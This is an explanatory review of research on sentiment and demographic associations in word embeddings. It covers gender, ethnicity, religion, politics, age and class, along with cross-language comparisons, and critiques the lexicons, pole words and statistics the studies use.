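| Axis | General Inquirer: lowest and highest of seven models | General Inquirer: average | WEAT list: average |
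|---|---|---|---|
| Men to women | 0.05 to 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Male to female relatives | 0.03 to 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Boys to girls | 0.06 to 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Masculinity to femininity | 0.04 to 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Male to female first names | −0.10 to 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| White to Black people | −0.19 to 0.21 | −0.04 | −0.31 |
| European American to African American names | −0.23 to −0.03 | −0.14 | −0.34 |
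| White to Hispanic people | −0.13 to 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.14 |
| White to Asian people | −0.11 to 0.04 | −0.04 | −0.09 |
| Heterosexual to homosexual people | −0.14 to 0.13 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Religious to non-religious people | −0.23 to 0.16 | −0.05 | 0.11 |
| Christians to Muslims | −0.38 to −0.14 | −0.28 | −0.53 |

On the axis from men to women, positive words lean toward the female end in all seven models, with an average lean of 0.19. If positions roughly follow a bell curve and the labels are balanced, a randomly chosen positive word lies further toward the female end than a randomly chosen negative word about 61% of the time. The tendency is mild, and the labels account for less than 4% of the variance in the words' positions.

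The Twitter model is the exception, with leans of 0.00 to 0.06 on the five gender axes. Rozado describes it as the only model with no apparent gender bias overall. People on Twitter may write about men and women more evenly, or the model's gender axis may be worse, since the model has the lowest quality score of the seven and 200 dimensions instead of 300. Poor quality can't be the whole explanation, because the same model leans 0.22 toward the young on the age axis, about as much as Google News does.

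First names are the other exception. In five of the seven models, the axis from male to female names barely leans toward positive or negative sentiment. The preprint's figures for the other two have opposite signs, 0.26 in the fastText model trained on web pages and −0.10 in the GloVe model trained on Wikipedia and newswire. Sutton and colleagues had also found no clear difference between male and female names on their longer list.

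The names came from a list of the 200 most popular for each sex among American children born in the 1960s. The list cuts names off after eight letters, so the female pole contains *Elizabet* and *Stephani*. It also contains *Hope*, *Faith* and *Grace*, which share a vector with the ordinary words in a model that ignores capital letters. Those three names should make pleasant words align more with women, which makes the near-zero result more striking.

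So the lean toward women appears mainly in words for the category, such as *women*, *girls* and *femininity*, and hardly at all in the names of individual women. Reporting habits may explain part of it, since crime reports often mention *a man*. Rozado notes that *murderer* and *beggar* lie closer to men in most models, as do *programmer* and *engineer*, but doesn't test any explanation and says the causes of such associations are often unclear.

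### Ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation

For African American names, all seven models have a negative lean, from −0.03 to −0.23. This confirms the 2017 finding with a much larger set of sentiment words. The preprint took both lists of names from Caliskan and colleagues, so it doesn't test whether the finding holds for other names.

The results for ordinary group words are much less stable. On the axis from white to Black people, the lean is −0.19 in Google News and 0.21 in the GloVe model trained on Wikipedia and newswire. Both are statistically significant, despite being in opposite directions. This may be partly because *white* and *black* are also colour words.

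The combined p-value is even more misleading for the axis from white to Hispanic people. The average lean is 0.00, yet Rozado's preprint reports an extremely small combined p-value. It combined the seven models' p-values by Fisher's method, which multiplies them together and ignores the direction of each result. Strong leans in opposite directions therefore produce a very small combined p-value even when they average to zero.

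On the axis from Christians to Muslims, the negative words lie toward Muslims in every model. The average, −0.28, is the largest General Inquirer average in the table, and the published paper reports the same direction for every additional lexicon. This is the most consistent result about a religious or ethnic group. The cause is again uncertain, because news about wars and attacks would put *Muslims* near words for violence even if the writers were not hostile to Muslims.

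The results for sexual orientation differ between models, and Rozado calls them inconclusive. The results for religious and non-religious people also differ, although several models tend to associate non-religious people with more negative words.

### Age, class and looks

Positive words lean toward youth, wealth and good looks in all seven models. In Rozado's preprint, the lean for age with the General Inquirer lexicon is 0.25 in Google News and 0.13 to 0.22 in the first three GloVe models. With the WEAT list, the average lean is 0.36 for age, 0.69 for class and 0.81 for looks.

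The pole words make the last two results less dramatic than they look. In the preprint, the axis for looks runs from *ugly* and *unattractive* to *beautiful*, *handsome*, *cute* and *attractive*. The class axis starts from *poor*, *impoverished*, *penniless*, *broke*, *insolvent* and *bankrupt*. The words at these negative poles are unpleasant even when they don't describe a person, so both axes are close to plain valence axes, like the one from disease to health. The WEAT list contains *ugly* and *poverty*. A lean of 0.81 on such an axis mostly reflects the opposite valence of *ugly* and *beautiful*.

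An axis can show how an embedding treats a group of people only if the words at its poles are neutral. The published paper describes the lower end of the class axis as working- and middle-class people and reports a lean in the same direction. This is better evidence of an association with a social group, because *working-class* is not an insult.

Rozado doubts whether all these associations should be called bias. People fear death, which is closely tied to old age, and most people would rather be rich than poor. Text from societies that revere their elders might not have the same negative association with old age, but this can't be determined from the seven models tested because they are all English.

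### Politics

Positive words lean toward liberals and negative words toward conservatives in all seven models. Rozado's preprint has six political axes, and their average leans differ widely with the WEAT list.

| Political axis, from right to left | WEAT list: average |
|---|---|
| Conservatives to liberals | 0.38 |
| Famous conservatives to famous liberals | 0.34 |
| Conservatism to liberalism, as ideas | 0.31 |
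| Republicans to Democrats | 0.27 |
| Extreme right to extreme left | 0.17 |
| Republican to Democratic presidential candidates | 0.04 |

All 17 lexicons lean in the same direction. For famous people, they lean toward liberals by 0.17 to 0.54, and for the extremes of right and left, the range is 0.13 to 0.44.

This lean may depend on the poles, some of which are lopsided. The pole for conservative ideas includes *illiberalism*, a word that critics use far more than conservatives do, while the opposite pole includes *egalitarianism*. The axis of extremes has *nazism* and *fascism* at one pole and *socialism* and *communism* at the other. *Progressive* is a compliment in everyday English. The axis of presidential candidates avoids such words, and its lean is close to zero. But it includes Donald Trump, whose candidacy came after the word2vec and GloVe models, which date from 2013 and 2014.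 It also uses surnames alone, and *Bush* and *Gore* are ordinary words in any model that ignores capitals.

The axis of famous people provides stronger evidence. It has twenty people on each side, chosen from a newspaper's ranking of influential Americans, and it leans against conservatives on every lexicon. Together with the other axes, it makes a general tilt against conservatives in these models likely, though the size of the tilt is uncertain.

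A mixed corpus can't show who wrote the unflattering sentences. If half the writers disparage conservatives and a quarter disparage liberals, the corpus as a whole leans against conservatives, though no single writer need have that same lean. In *Using word embeddings to probe sentiment associations of politically loaded terms*, Rozado and the sociologist Musa al-Gharbi later used news and opinion articles, which have the advantage that each comes from a known media outlet.

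### How well the lexicons and models agree

To measure agreement, Rozado correlated each lexicon's leans across the axes with those of the other lexicons. The average correlation was 0.84. The same calculation for the seven models gave 0.77.

Rozado concludes that the lexicons measure a similar kind of positivity and negativity, and this seems right. In the preprint, the results of the Opinion Lexicon, NRC Emotion and AFINN, which come from different research groups, correlate at 0.97 or higher with one another. But the 17 lexicons are not independent replications, because seven come from the General Inquirer and the lists overlap. By the preprint's counts, they have about 30,000 entries in all but only 15,635 different words.

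The lowest agreement in the preprint, 0.40, is between the WEAT list and a General Inquirer list of about 150 words for gaining or losing enlightenment. Words for learning and misunderstanding are somewhat related to valence, but they cover only a small part of it.

Two models can also agree closely across all axes and still disagree about any one of them. Axes with large leans, such as looks and religion, dominate the correlation, while those near zero barely affect it. In Rozado's preprint, the Google News model and the GloVe model trained on Wikipedia and newswire correlate at 0.65, but they have opposite signs on five of the twelve axes in the longer table above: first names, Black people, Hispanic people, sexual orientation and religiosity. For a question about one group, the results for that axis matter more than the overall 0.77.

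Rozado concludes that a list of only fifty words, like the WEAT list, can mislead, and singles out two axes on which it differs from the larger lexicons. On the gender axis, the WEAT list shows no lean, while most of the other lexicons show one toward women. On the religiosity axis, it suggests a lean against religious people, while most of the others suggest a mild lean against the non-religious.

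The WEAT results don't contradict those from the other lexicons. With fifty words, the WEAT averages have a margin of error of about 0.28 either way, and averaging over seven models does little to reduce it because all seven are tested on the same words. The WEAT average of 0.02 for men and women is therefore compatible with a true lean of 0.19, and the average of 0.11 for religiosity is compatible with −0.05.

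For religiosity, the results depend more on the model than on the lexicon. The General Inquirer and the WEAT list both give their highest value in Google News and their lowest in the smaller GloVe model trained on web pages. Their leans correlate at about 0.91 across the seven models, so the two lexicons give largely the same picture of which models favour believers most. The WEAT values are 0.16 higher on average, which is enough to change the sign of the average.

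The General Inquirer is a large lexicon, but it shows no overall lean for nouns such as *blacks* and *African Americans*, while most of the other lexicons show a slight and consistent negative one. Rozado takes this as a reason to use several lexicons, since each covers only some of the words people use to express approval and dislike. Because results on this axis vary so much between models, a very slight average lean is weak evidence about any particular model.

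### The choice of pole words

Researchers choose pole words by hand, and different researchers might choose different words. Rozado argues that this has a limited effect. Similar words have similar vectors, so adding *pretty* to *beautiful* and *handsome* hardly changes the direction of their sum. An unrelated word would change it more, but any single word has little effect in a long list.

Rozado tested the argument by randomly removing 25%, 50% or 75% of the words from each pole, rebuilding the axis and measuring the lean again. The results are averages across models and 500 runs at each level of deletion. Removing a quarter of the words left the average leans almost unchanged. Larger cuts often made them smaller but rarely reversed them. The axes built from long lists of names held up well even with three quarters of the names removed.

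This is good evidence that no single word accounts for the results. It is weaker evidence that the choice of words was unbiased, because every shortened list is drawn from Rozado's own. If all the words for conservatives on the list have an unflattering tone, those in every random half will too. Averaging over 500 runs also hides how much the lean varied between runs.

Rozado's preprint contains two versions of the WEAT results, which differ on sexual orientation but match on the other axes they share. In one version, the words shown for the second pole are *gay* and *gays*, and the average lean is −0.03, with four models positive and three negative. In the other, they are *homosexual* and *homosexuals*, and the average is −0.19, with six of the seven models negative. Both labels refer to much the same people, but *homosexual* is more clinical, and writers who disapprove of gay people may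 prefer it. Changing the label moved the average lean by 0.16, almost as much as the whole gender lean on the General Inquirer.

The same difficulty affects most work in the field. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected hand-picked word lists, which they call seed words, from earlier studies of bias and recorded where the words came from and why researchers chose them. They observe that researchers still have little guidance for selecting them. A sensible precaution is to build each axis several times, using lists drawn up independently by different people, and to report the spread of the results.

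### Victims and wrongdoers

Words with the same negative label can express very different attitudes. Rozado gives the example of *sufferer*, which invites sympathy, and *uncompassionate*, which is a reproach. Sentiment lexicons often label both negative. If an embedding places a group near negative words, the training text may describe the group's misfortunes or condemn its conduct, and the correlation is the same in either case.

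The General Inquirer's list of vices, one of the 17 lexicons, has this ambiguity in its definition. According to Rozado's preprint, the list covers words for moral disapproval or misfortune.

The training method adds to the problem. In the sentence *the gang attacked the tourists*, both *gang* and *tourists* occur near *attacked*, so skip-gram training pushes both vectors toward it without recording who attacked whom. Other sentences will separate the two words somewhat, since gangs also get *arrested* and tourists get *robbed*, but a sentiment lexicon counts all of these verbs as negative.

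To find out what kind of negativity was involved, Rozado used a three-step procedure based on WordNet, an English database in which lexicographers have recorded relations between words, including opposites.

1. Take 3,872 pairs of antonyms, such as *unintelligent* and *intelligent*, and build an axis from each pair.
2. Compute the cosine between each antonym axis and a demographic axis.
3. Rank the pairs by that cosine and read the ones at the top.

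A pair such as *paternal* and *maternal* should line up closely with the gender axis, while *centripetal* and *centrifugal* should be nearly perpendicular to it.

On the conservative–liberal axis, the thirty best-aligned word pairs mostly described character. The conservative end aligned with words such as *narrowminded*, *intolerant*, *stingy* and *violent*, and the liberal end with *broad-minded*, *tolerant*, *generous* and *nonviolent*. When Rozado took the hundred best-aligned pairs and kept those whose words also appear in the General Inquirer, the negative words fell mainly on the conservative side in every model. Because these words are criticisms, sympathy for suffering can't explain the negative association with conservatives.

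The ranking should be read with caution, because some pairs would rank highly by chance. If the pairs were independent, a random axis in 300 dimensions would have a cosine above 0.15 or below -0.15 with about thirty of the 3,872. Chance would scatter flattering words over both ends, which did not happen here. But the pairs are far from independent. Of the 17 different words that the paper lists for the conservative end, 11 are negated forms such as *unsupportive*, *undemocratic* and *impolite*, and their axes may share a common direction from the negated form to the plain one. *Progressive* is a separate problem because it is both one of the antonyms and one of the words defining the liberal pole. Rozado left it out of one chart because it was an outlier that distorted the picture.

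The method is still an improvement on correlation alone, because it shows which words produce a lean toward one group. It would be just as useful for African American names, where associations with *poverty* and with *dishonesty* would need different explanations.

### Is a lean a bias?

Rozado concludes from the gender results that concern about embeddings' bias against women is "perhaps overstated". The preprint was blunter, calling the concern "probably exaggerated" and stating that embeddings have no systemic bias against women.

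The data rule out the claim that words for women are generally nearer to negative words in these models. They have much less bearing on stereotypes about work, since words for women can be closer to pleasant words while male names are closer to career words, as they were in the 2017 tests. A program that ranks applicants for an engineering job might depend on how close a name or phrase is to *engineer*, and the average position of thousands of words like *lovely* and *cruel* would not correct a bias there. Rozado answers that words for men are also closer to low-status words such as *janitor* and *beggar*. That is a fair reply to the claim that embeddings favour men in everything, but it does not help a woman whom such a program ranks too low.

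Gender bias also covers more than average valence. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* defines it as systematic negative treatment of people because of their gender, which can range from subtle sexist remarks and stereotypes to hate speech. Puttick, Ikae and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of bias detection methods for non-English word embeddings*, point to stereotypes in image generation, machine translation and the ranking of CVs. A pleasant stereotype can still do harm in any of these, and the words that lean toward women may be pleasant but suggest weakness. The direction of the gender lean is also unsettled, since a later comparison of 45 languages found the opposite result for English.

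Rozado also suggests that researchers have a blind spot. Most of them work in universities where liberals far outnumber conservatives, and liberals are especially alert to discrimination against women and ethnic minorities. That could explain why 19 papers described bias against women and none described bias against men or conservatives. Rozado concedes that this doesn't explain the neglect of Muslims, whom liberal researchers would presumably also want to protect. The pattern may also have arisen because later researchers followed the topics of the first well-known papers, and because embeddings capture gender much better than class or politics.

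The survey shows that research was concentrated on gender, but not why. Less attention to other topics, such as politics, is not evidence that the findings on gender or occupational stereotypes were wrong.

Whether a lean counts as a bias depends partly on the definition. Rozado adopts one described in the paper as common, in which any departure from equal results for different groups is bias, whatever the facts about those groups. By that definition, the leans against men, Muslims, conservatives and old people are all biases, and a researcher who applies the word to associations between women and occupations can't consistently withhold it from these. But Rozado is uneasy with the definition and would prefer separate terms, since using "bias" for different cases invites confusion. A model may reproduce a real difference between groups, such as the small number of women among plumbers, or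 it may get the facts about a group wrong and treat its members worse as a result.

The distinction works well for occupations because there are statistics to compare with. In the Google News model, the positions of occupations on the gender axis correlate strongly with the share of women in each job, and the positions of countries on an axis of economic development correlate with their gross domestic product. There are no comparable statistics on how pleasant women, Muslims or conservatives are, so nobody can check whether a sentiment lean of 0.19 or −0.28 is accurate. The nearest substitute is a survey of how people feel about each group, which could be used to check whether the embedding matches opinion but not whether the opinion is fair.

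## Pleasantness and dominance of words associated with women and men

In *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022) found that words closer to women tend to be more pleasant, while words closer to men tend to be more arousing and more dominant. They used the NRC VAD lexicon, which rates valence, arousal and dominance separately. Most of the lexicons in Rozado's study record only whether a word is positive or negative, so they give *triumphant* and *cosy* the same label, even though only *triumphant* suggests power.

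### Gender scores and human ratings

The study uses two of Rozado's seven embeddings, the largest GloVe and fastText models, both trained on web pages. It gives every word an SC-WEAT score, which compares the word's closeness to eight female words (*female*, *she*, *her*, *hers*, *woman*, *girl*, *daughter* and *sister*) with its closeness to their eight male counterparts. A positive score means the word is closer to the female words.

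For the human ratings, online workers saw four words at a time and picked the highest and the lowest on one dimension. Their choices give each word a value from 0 to 1. Caliskan and colleagues computed Spearman correlations between these ratings and the gender scores for the roughly 19,660 lexicon words that have vectors. In the table, a positive correlation means that words with higher ratings tend to be more associated with women, and "strongly gendered" words have gender scores of at least 0.8 in either direction.

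| Rating | GloVe: all words | GloVe: 1,000 most frequent | GloVe: strongly gendered | fastText: all words | fastText: 1,000 most frequent | fastText: strongly gendered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Arousal | −0.12 | −0.11 | −0.16 | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Dominance | −0.20 | −0.16 | −0.28 | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.09 |

These tendencies are weak. If the ratings and scores roughly follow bell curves, then of two words picked at random, the word with the more female score is more pleasant about 52% of the time in GloVe and 55% in fastText. The word with the more male score is more dominant about 57% of the time in GloVe and 52% in fastText.

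The valence result is in the same direction as Rozado's but smaller than the average lean of 0.19 on the General Inquirer. The lexicons probably explain part of the difference, since the General Inquirer lists only positive and negative words, while NRC VAD also has neutral ones such as *encrypt*. The two models nearly agree on valence among the 1,000 most frequent words but differ more when rarer words are included. This may be because rare words in the lexicon tend to be less pleasant and GloVe, according to *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023), tends to score rare words as female.

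Caliskan and colleagues also note that the correlations grow as the words become more strongly gendered. Some of this growth is automatic, because removing weakly gendered words widens the spread of gender scores among those that remain, which raises a correlation even if the underlying relationship stays the same. The gender scores of the 100,000 most frequent GloVe words are close to a bell curve, and for a curve of that width, keeping only the strongly gendered words would multiply a weak Pearson correlation by about 1.7. Most of the increases in the table are smaller than that, and only the GloVe valence correlation grows by more, from 0.07 to 0.17.

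### Pleasantness at equal dominance

In both models, words associated with women are more pleasant but less dominant than words associated with men. The difference in pleasantness alone would make women's words slightly more dominant, because valence (pleasantness) and dominance correlate at 0.49 in the NRC VAD lexicon.

The overlap between the two ratings also hides part of each result. A partial correlation estimates how female scores relate to valence among words of equal dominance. Write $r_{gV}$ and $r_{gD}$ for the correlations of the gender score with valence and dominance, and $r_{VD}$ for the correlation between the two ratings:

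$$r_{gV\cdot D}=\frac{r_{gV}-r_{gD}\,r_{VD}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{gD}^2)(1-r_{VD}^2)}}$$

With the table's figures for all words, this formula gives a correlation for valence of about 0.20 in both GloVe and fastText. The raw correlations of 0.07 and 0.14 overstated the difference between the models. The same calculation for dominance, among words of equal valence, gives about −0.27 in GloVe and −0.16 in fastText. The formula is only approximate for rank correlations. In both embeddings, "pleasant but weak" describes the words associated with women better than "pleasant" does.

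Calling low-dominance words "weak" can mislead, because the raters' instructions described the low end of the scale as *cared-for* and *guided* as well as *submissive* and *weak*. Words about babies, who are cared for, will often appear near words for mothers. They lower the dominance of words associated with women, even though the mother is the one in charge.

### Technology, kitchens and slurs

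Correlations across a whole lexicon don't show which words are associated with women or men, so Caliskan and colleagues took the 1,000 most frequent GloVe words with a female score of at least 0.5 and the 1,000 most frequent with a male score of at least 0.5. They sorted each set into eleven clusters by similarity and labeled each cluster.

The clusters of words associated with men include big technology companies, engineering, sports, religion, and war and violence. Those associated with women include beauty, cooking, fashion, health and relationships, and luxury, as well as two clusters of sexual profanities and pornographic terms. These two clusters together contain a little over 100 of the 1,000 words, while the male cluster for war and violence contains about 75.

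The pornographic clusters also contain *girl*, *mom*, *teen* and *Asian*, evidently because these words often appear on pornographic web pages. *Girl* is one of the eight words that define the female side, so including it makes sexual vocabulary score closer to that side. Replacing it with *businesswoman* might change the results somewhat.

A set of words can contain these demeaning clusters and still have a higher average valence. The example below uses invented valence ratings for 100 female and 100 male words, with shares of slurs and violent words that roughly match the sizes of the real clusters.

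| Words | Pleasant (0.70) | Neutral (0.50) | Very unpleasant (0.10) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 40 | 50 | 10 slurs | 0.54 |
| Male | 25 | 67 | 8 words for violence | 0.52 |

The female average is higher even though the female list has more very unpleasant words. The slurs lower the average, which would be 0.59 without them, but fifteen extra pleasant words, such as *wedding* and *delicious*, more than offset them. The average does not distinguish between *kill*, which names an act, and *slut*, which is a judgment on a woman.

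The same study finds that common words mostly lean male. In GloVe, 774 of the 1,000 most frequent words (77%) are closer to the male words, and in fastText 651 are. These counts include slight leans, and 305 of the GloVe words have scores smaller than 0.2 in either direction. Among those with scores above 0.5, 178 lean male and 37 lean female, a more uneven split. The male share falls to 65% among the top 10,000 words and 55% among the top 100,000. Caliskan and colleagues interpret the male lean as a "masculine default", meaning that people treat men as the standard case and mark women as the exception. *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men* supports this idea with a different test, which found that words for *person* were more similar to words for *man* than to words for *woman* in a corpus of over 630 billion words. The frequency effect in GloVe could still explain at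 least part of the 77%.

The grammatical evidence is less consistent. Nouns make up more than three quarters of the top words for each gender, although the paper's abstract describes the male words as typically verbs, such as *fight*, and the female words as typically adjectives and adverbs. Among the 10,000 most frequent words associated with each gender, GloVe has more female verbs than male ones (769 to 594), while fastText has more male verbs (613 to 482). Both have more female adjectives, but the difference is large in GloVe (857 to 495) and small in fastText (570 to 524). The verb counts therefore don't establish that these texts present men as more active.

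### What psychology predicts

Psychologists had reason to expect pleasant words to be associated more with women. Alice Eagly and Antonio Mladinic reported in 1989 that people hold more favourable attitudes toward women than toward men, a result now known as the "women are wonderful" effect. The favourable traits people attribute to women are largely communal, such as kindness and helpfulness. People can view women favourably in this way and still believe that men are better suited to positions of power.

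Peter Glick and Susan Fiske developed that combination into a theory of ambivalent sexism in 1996. Stańczak and Augenstein describe hostile sexism as openly negative, and benevolent sexism as feeling positive to the person who holds it but still resting on stereotypes and male dominance. They also cite a 2007 study in which benevolent sexism impaired women's cognitive performance more than hostile sexism did.

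The theory fits the embeddings loosely, with pleasant but less dominant words matching benevolent sexism and the slurs matching hostile sexism. Attitude studies measure what people think of women, whereas an embedding mixes opinions of women with everything else on the same pages. The female clusters include *cinnamon*, *earrings* and *balcony*, and one consists of advertising words such as *FREE* and *CLICK*. Shops praise their goods, and many pages that sell jewellery, cosmetics or spa holidays address women. A good part of the pleasantness of the words associated with women could come from such pages, even if their writers had no particular opinion of women. Likewise, the slurs come partly from pornography, where they label videos.

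One way to separate the explanations would be to use only adjectives that describe character, such as *generous* or *timid*, and leave out words for things. If the words associated with women were still more pleasant than those associated with men, that would be better evidence of the attitude that Eagly and Mladinic measured.

### Does violence explain the male side?

Words associated with men might score as less pleasant simply because so much writing about men concerns war and crime. Valence scores alone can't show whether this is true, because *murderer* and *penniless* are both very unpleasant but only *murderer* is threatening. In *Ousiometrics*, Dodds, Alshaabi and colleagues (2026) propose dimensions that separate the two words.

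Dodds and colleagues argue that valence, arousal and dominance are not the natural axes of word meaning. In the NRC VAD ratings, valence correlates at −0.27 with arousal and at 0.49 with dominance, and arousal and dominance correlate at 0.30, although researchers have usually treated the three as independent. Dodds and colleagues attribute the correlations to the rating instructions, which define each end of a scale by several loosely related words. They then derive new axes from the ratings.

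1. Treat each word as a point with three coordinates, its ratings for valence, arousal and dominance.
2. Use singular value decomposition to find the perpendicular directions along which the points spread most.
3. Read the words at the ends of each direction and name it. The results are goodness (55.6% of the variance), aggression (35.3%) and lack of structure (9.1%).
4. Rotate the first two directions by 45 degrees, which gives power and danger.

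In terms of the original ratings, the danger direction is

$$\text{danger}\approx-0.72\,V+0.69\,A+0.04\,D$$

Words score high on danger if they are unpleasant and arousing, and their dominance rating has little effect. *Murderer*, *earthquake* and *toxic* are at the dangerous end of the scale, and *serenity* and *tranquil* are at the safe end. Power combines the ratings for pleasantness, arousal and dominance, with the most weight on dominance, and ranges from *empty* at the low end to *success* at the high end.

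The rotation is the most debatable step, since the ratings don't require it and it leaves power and danger correlated at −0.22. Dodds and colleagues justify it with seven collections of text, including Jane Austen's novels, *The New York Times* and Twitter. When they weighted words by how often people use them, safe words clearly predominated in every collection, while powerful and weak words were roughly balanced. They think the tilt toward positive words found in earlier research is really a tilt toward safe ones.

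Their main text doesn't discuss gender, but combining their weights with the 2022 correlations gives a rough answer. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of each rating, in units that make the total variance 1. The correlation between a word's female score and its danger is then approximately

$$r_{g,\text{danger}}\approx\frac{-0.72\,s_V r_{gV}+0.69\,s_A r_{gA}+0.04\,s_D r_{gD}}{s_{\text{danger}}}$$

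The standard deviations are about 0.67 for valence and danger and about 0.53 for arousal and dominance. The same method works for the other directions.

| Direction | GloVe | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| Goodness | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Aggression | −0.20 | −0.15 |
| Power | −0.12 | −0.02 |
| Danger | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Lack of structure | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Words associated with men are more dangerous, aggressive and structured in both models. Dodds and colleagues illustrate the structured quality with *protocol* and *corporation*. In GloVe, the female advantage in goodness disappears. Goodness includes a good deal of dominance, and the women's words' lower dominance scores offset their higher valence scores.

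The weights also show how much danger, power and structure each contribute to the valence correlation. In fastText, danger accounts for about 0.12 of the total 0.14. In GloVe, danger adds 0.09 and lack of structure adds 0.04, while power subtracts 0.06, leaving 0.07. By these figures, the association between women and pleasant words is mostly an association with safe words.

This is partly circular because danger is defined by low valence, so any difference in valence will produce some difference in danger. Arousal provides a check. If gender were related only to valence, its correlation with arousal would be about −0.02 in GloVe and −0.04 in fastText. It is −0.12 in both, so men's words are more arousing than their lower valence would imply. The violence explanation predicts this, though sports words could also contribute. A direct test would be to remove words for war, crime and weapons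 from the lexicon and recompute the correlations.

Even if violence fully explains why words for men are closer to unpleasant words, a program that uses the vectors will still place men nearer to threatening words, whatever the writers of the text thought of men.

### Gendered adjectives and the pay gap

If the positions of pleasant and powerful words reflect women's standing, they should differ between places where women are better and worse off. Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2019), in *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*, tested this by training separate word2vec embeddings on English tweets from 2018 for each of 99 countries, the 50 US states and Washington, D.C. The analysis of valence and dominance covers the US regions.

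They measured each adjective's position on the gender axis in all 51 embeddings and correlated those positions with a statistic such as women's earnings relative to men's, which ranged from 69.9 cents on the dollar in Utah to 91.2 in Vermont. They kept the adjectives for which the correlation accounted for more than 10% of the variance and looked up their ratings in the Warriner norms.

The adjectives that lean female where the pay gap is small had higher valence (pleasantness) and dominance than those that lean female where it is large ($p<10^{-7}$). The same pattern held for women's share of the workforce, of state legislators, and of mathematics and computer science degrees, but it was not significant for a gap in exercise. Valence and dominance correlate at 0.72 in the Warriner norms, so these are probably not two separate findings. The results can't show whether valence or dominance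 is associated with a smaller pay gap.

The tiny p-value also overstates the evidence because the adjectives, like the words of a large lexicon, are not independent, since they all come from the same 51 regions. The 10% cutoff is also fairly easy to pass. With 51 regions, about one adjective in forty would pass it by chance.

In regions where words for threats, such as *dangerous* and *scary*, lean more toward women, women earn less relative to men. This relationship accounts for 51% of the variance between regions. Friedman and colleagues suggest that men in some places respond to threatened masculinity by asserting dominance, but the tweets could equally mention threats that women face. In a comparison of training methods that used all regions to select the words, the relationship accounted for 61% of the variance with skip-gram word2vec but only 30% with GloVe.

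Friedman and colleagues say that their analysis does not establish causes. Attitudes that appear in tweets might hold down women's pay, or women's better jobs might change how people write about them. Income, industry and religion also differ between states and could affect both. The amount of text could also affect the results, since it ranged from 450,000 tweets for Wyoming to a sample of 10 million for the largest states. A small corpus gives noisier vectors, and small states differ from large ones in many other ways.

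Such a correlation can show that the vectors contain information about differences between places, whereas a lean alone could be an accident of training. It can't show that employers are more prejudiced in states with a larger lean, or explain how any particular woman's pay came about. Following the same states for a decade would be more informative, since it would show whether the language changes before or after the pay gap does.

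## Gender and sentiment across 45 languages

In *How language shapes prejudice against women*, DeFranza, Mishra and Mishra (2020) compared 45 languages and found that positive words are more strongly associated with men in languages with grammatical gender, such as Spanish and Russian, than in languages without it, such as Finnish and Turkish. In English, positive words were also slightly more associated with men, whereas Rozado found the opposite using large lexicons.

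### The same words in every language

DeFranza and colleagues used two sets of fastText vectors, one trained on Wikipedia and the other on Common Crawl, an archive of web pages.

1. Translate 216 English gender words, such as *he*, *uncle* and *waitress*, and the WEAT's 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words.
2. Remove duplicates created by translation, for example where *boy* and *girl* both become *child*.
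3. Check the vectors with other nouns. Positive ones such as *hero* and *holiday* must be significantly closer to the pleasant words, and negative ones such as *earthquake* and *arson* to the unpleasant words.
4. Score each gender word as the WEAT does, by its closeness to the pleasant words minus its closeness to the unpleasant ones.
5. Compare the men's words with the women's words, and apply the WEAT's shuffling test to the gap.

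Cebuano, Latin and Vietnamese failed the check in both corpora. Japanese and Welsh failed only in Wikipedia, and Hebrew only in Common Crawl. That left 44 languages for Wikipedia and 45 for Common Crawl. The check can detect bad vectors or bad translations of the sentiment words, but it doesn't test the gender words.

It is also not very strict, since the Chinese Wikipedia vectors passed even though their average cosines are about 0.88, compared with 0.16 to 0.29 in every other language. Nearly all the Chinese vectors point in much the same direction. The study compares raw cosines instead of dividing by their spread as the WEAT does, so a gap of 0.01 may not mean the same thing in every language.

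### Gendered and genderless languages

The table gives the average results from the supplement to DeFranza and colleagues' paper. Men's advantage is the men's figure minus the women's, and the last column counts the languages in which this difference is statistically significant.

| Corpus and type of language | Women: pleasant minus unpleasant | Men: pleasant minus unpleasant | Men's advantage | Languages significantly favouring men |
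|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, gendered | 0.0071 | 0.0229 | 0.0158 | 19 of 28 |
| Common Crawl, genderless | 0.0145 | 0.0165 | 0.0020 | 0 of 17 |
| Wikipedia, gendered | 0.0016 | 0.0111 | 0.0095 | 17 of 28 |
| Wikipedia, genderless | 0.0048 | 0.0070 | 0.0022 | 3 of 16 |

The contrast is less clear in Wikipedia, where three genderless languages (English, Esperanto and Estonian) significantly favour men and one, Korean, significantly favours women.

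The nineteen languages are also not fully independent evidence, because nine are Slavic and five are Romance, and related languages share vocabulary, grammar and history. DeFranza and colleagues therefore fitted a model that gives each language family its own baseline. The difference between gendered and genderless languages stayed the same, at 0.0074 in Wikipedia and 0.0137 in Common Crawl.

This control is weaker than it seems, because Indo-European is the only family with both gendered and genderless languages. In Common Crawl, it contains 26 of the 28 gendered languages but only three genderless ones, Armenian, English and Persian, so any comparison within a family depends on those three. Their gaps in Common Crawl are close to zero, as the theory predicts. In Wikipedia, Armenian's gap is also close to zero, but men's advantage is 0.0037 in Persian and 0.0081 in English, the latter close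 to the average of 0.0095 for gendered languages.

A second control used country indices of gender equality, corruption, religious diversity, climate and human development. Each language was given the average of its countries' values, weighted by how much each country contributes to that language's Wikipedia. Grammatical gender alone accounted for 21% of the variance between languages in Wikipedia and 30% in Common Crawl. Adding the five indices barely changed its estimated effect. Of the five, only corruption made a significant difference, and only in Common Crawl. This makes it less likely that wealth or development explains the result, although five indices can't capture every difference between countries.

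### The English figures

English has no masculine or feminine nouns for objects, so grammar can't explain its result. These are its average cosines.

| Corpus and gender words | Pleasant words | Unpleasant words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, women | 0.2220 | 0.2137 | 0.0083 |
| Wikipedia, men | 0.2100 | 0.1936 | 0.0164 |
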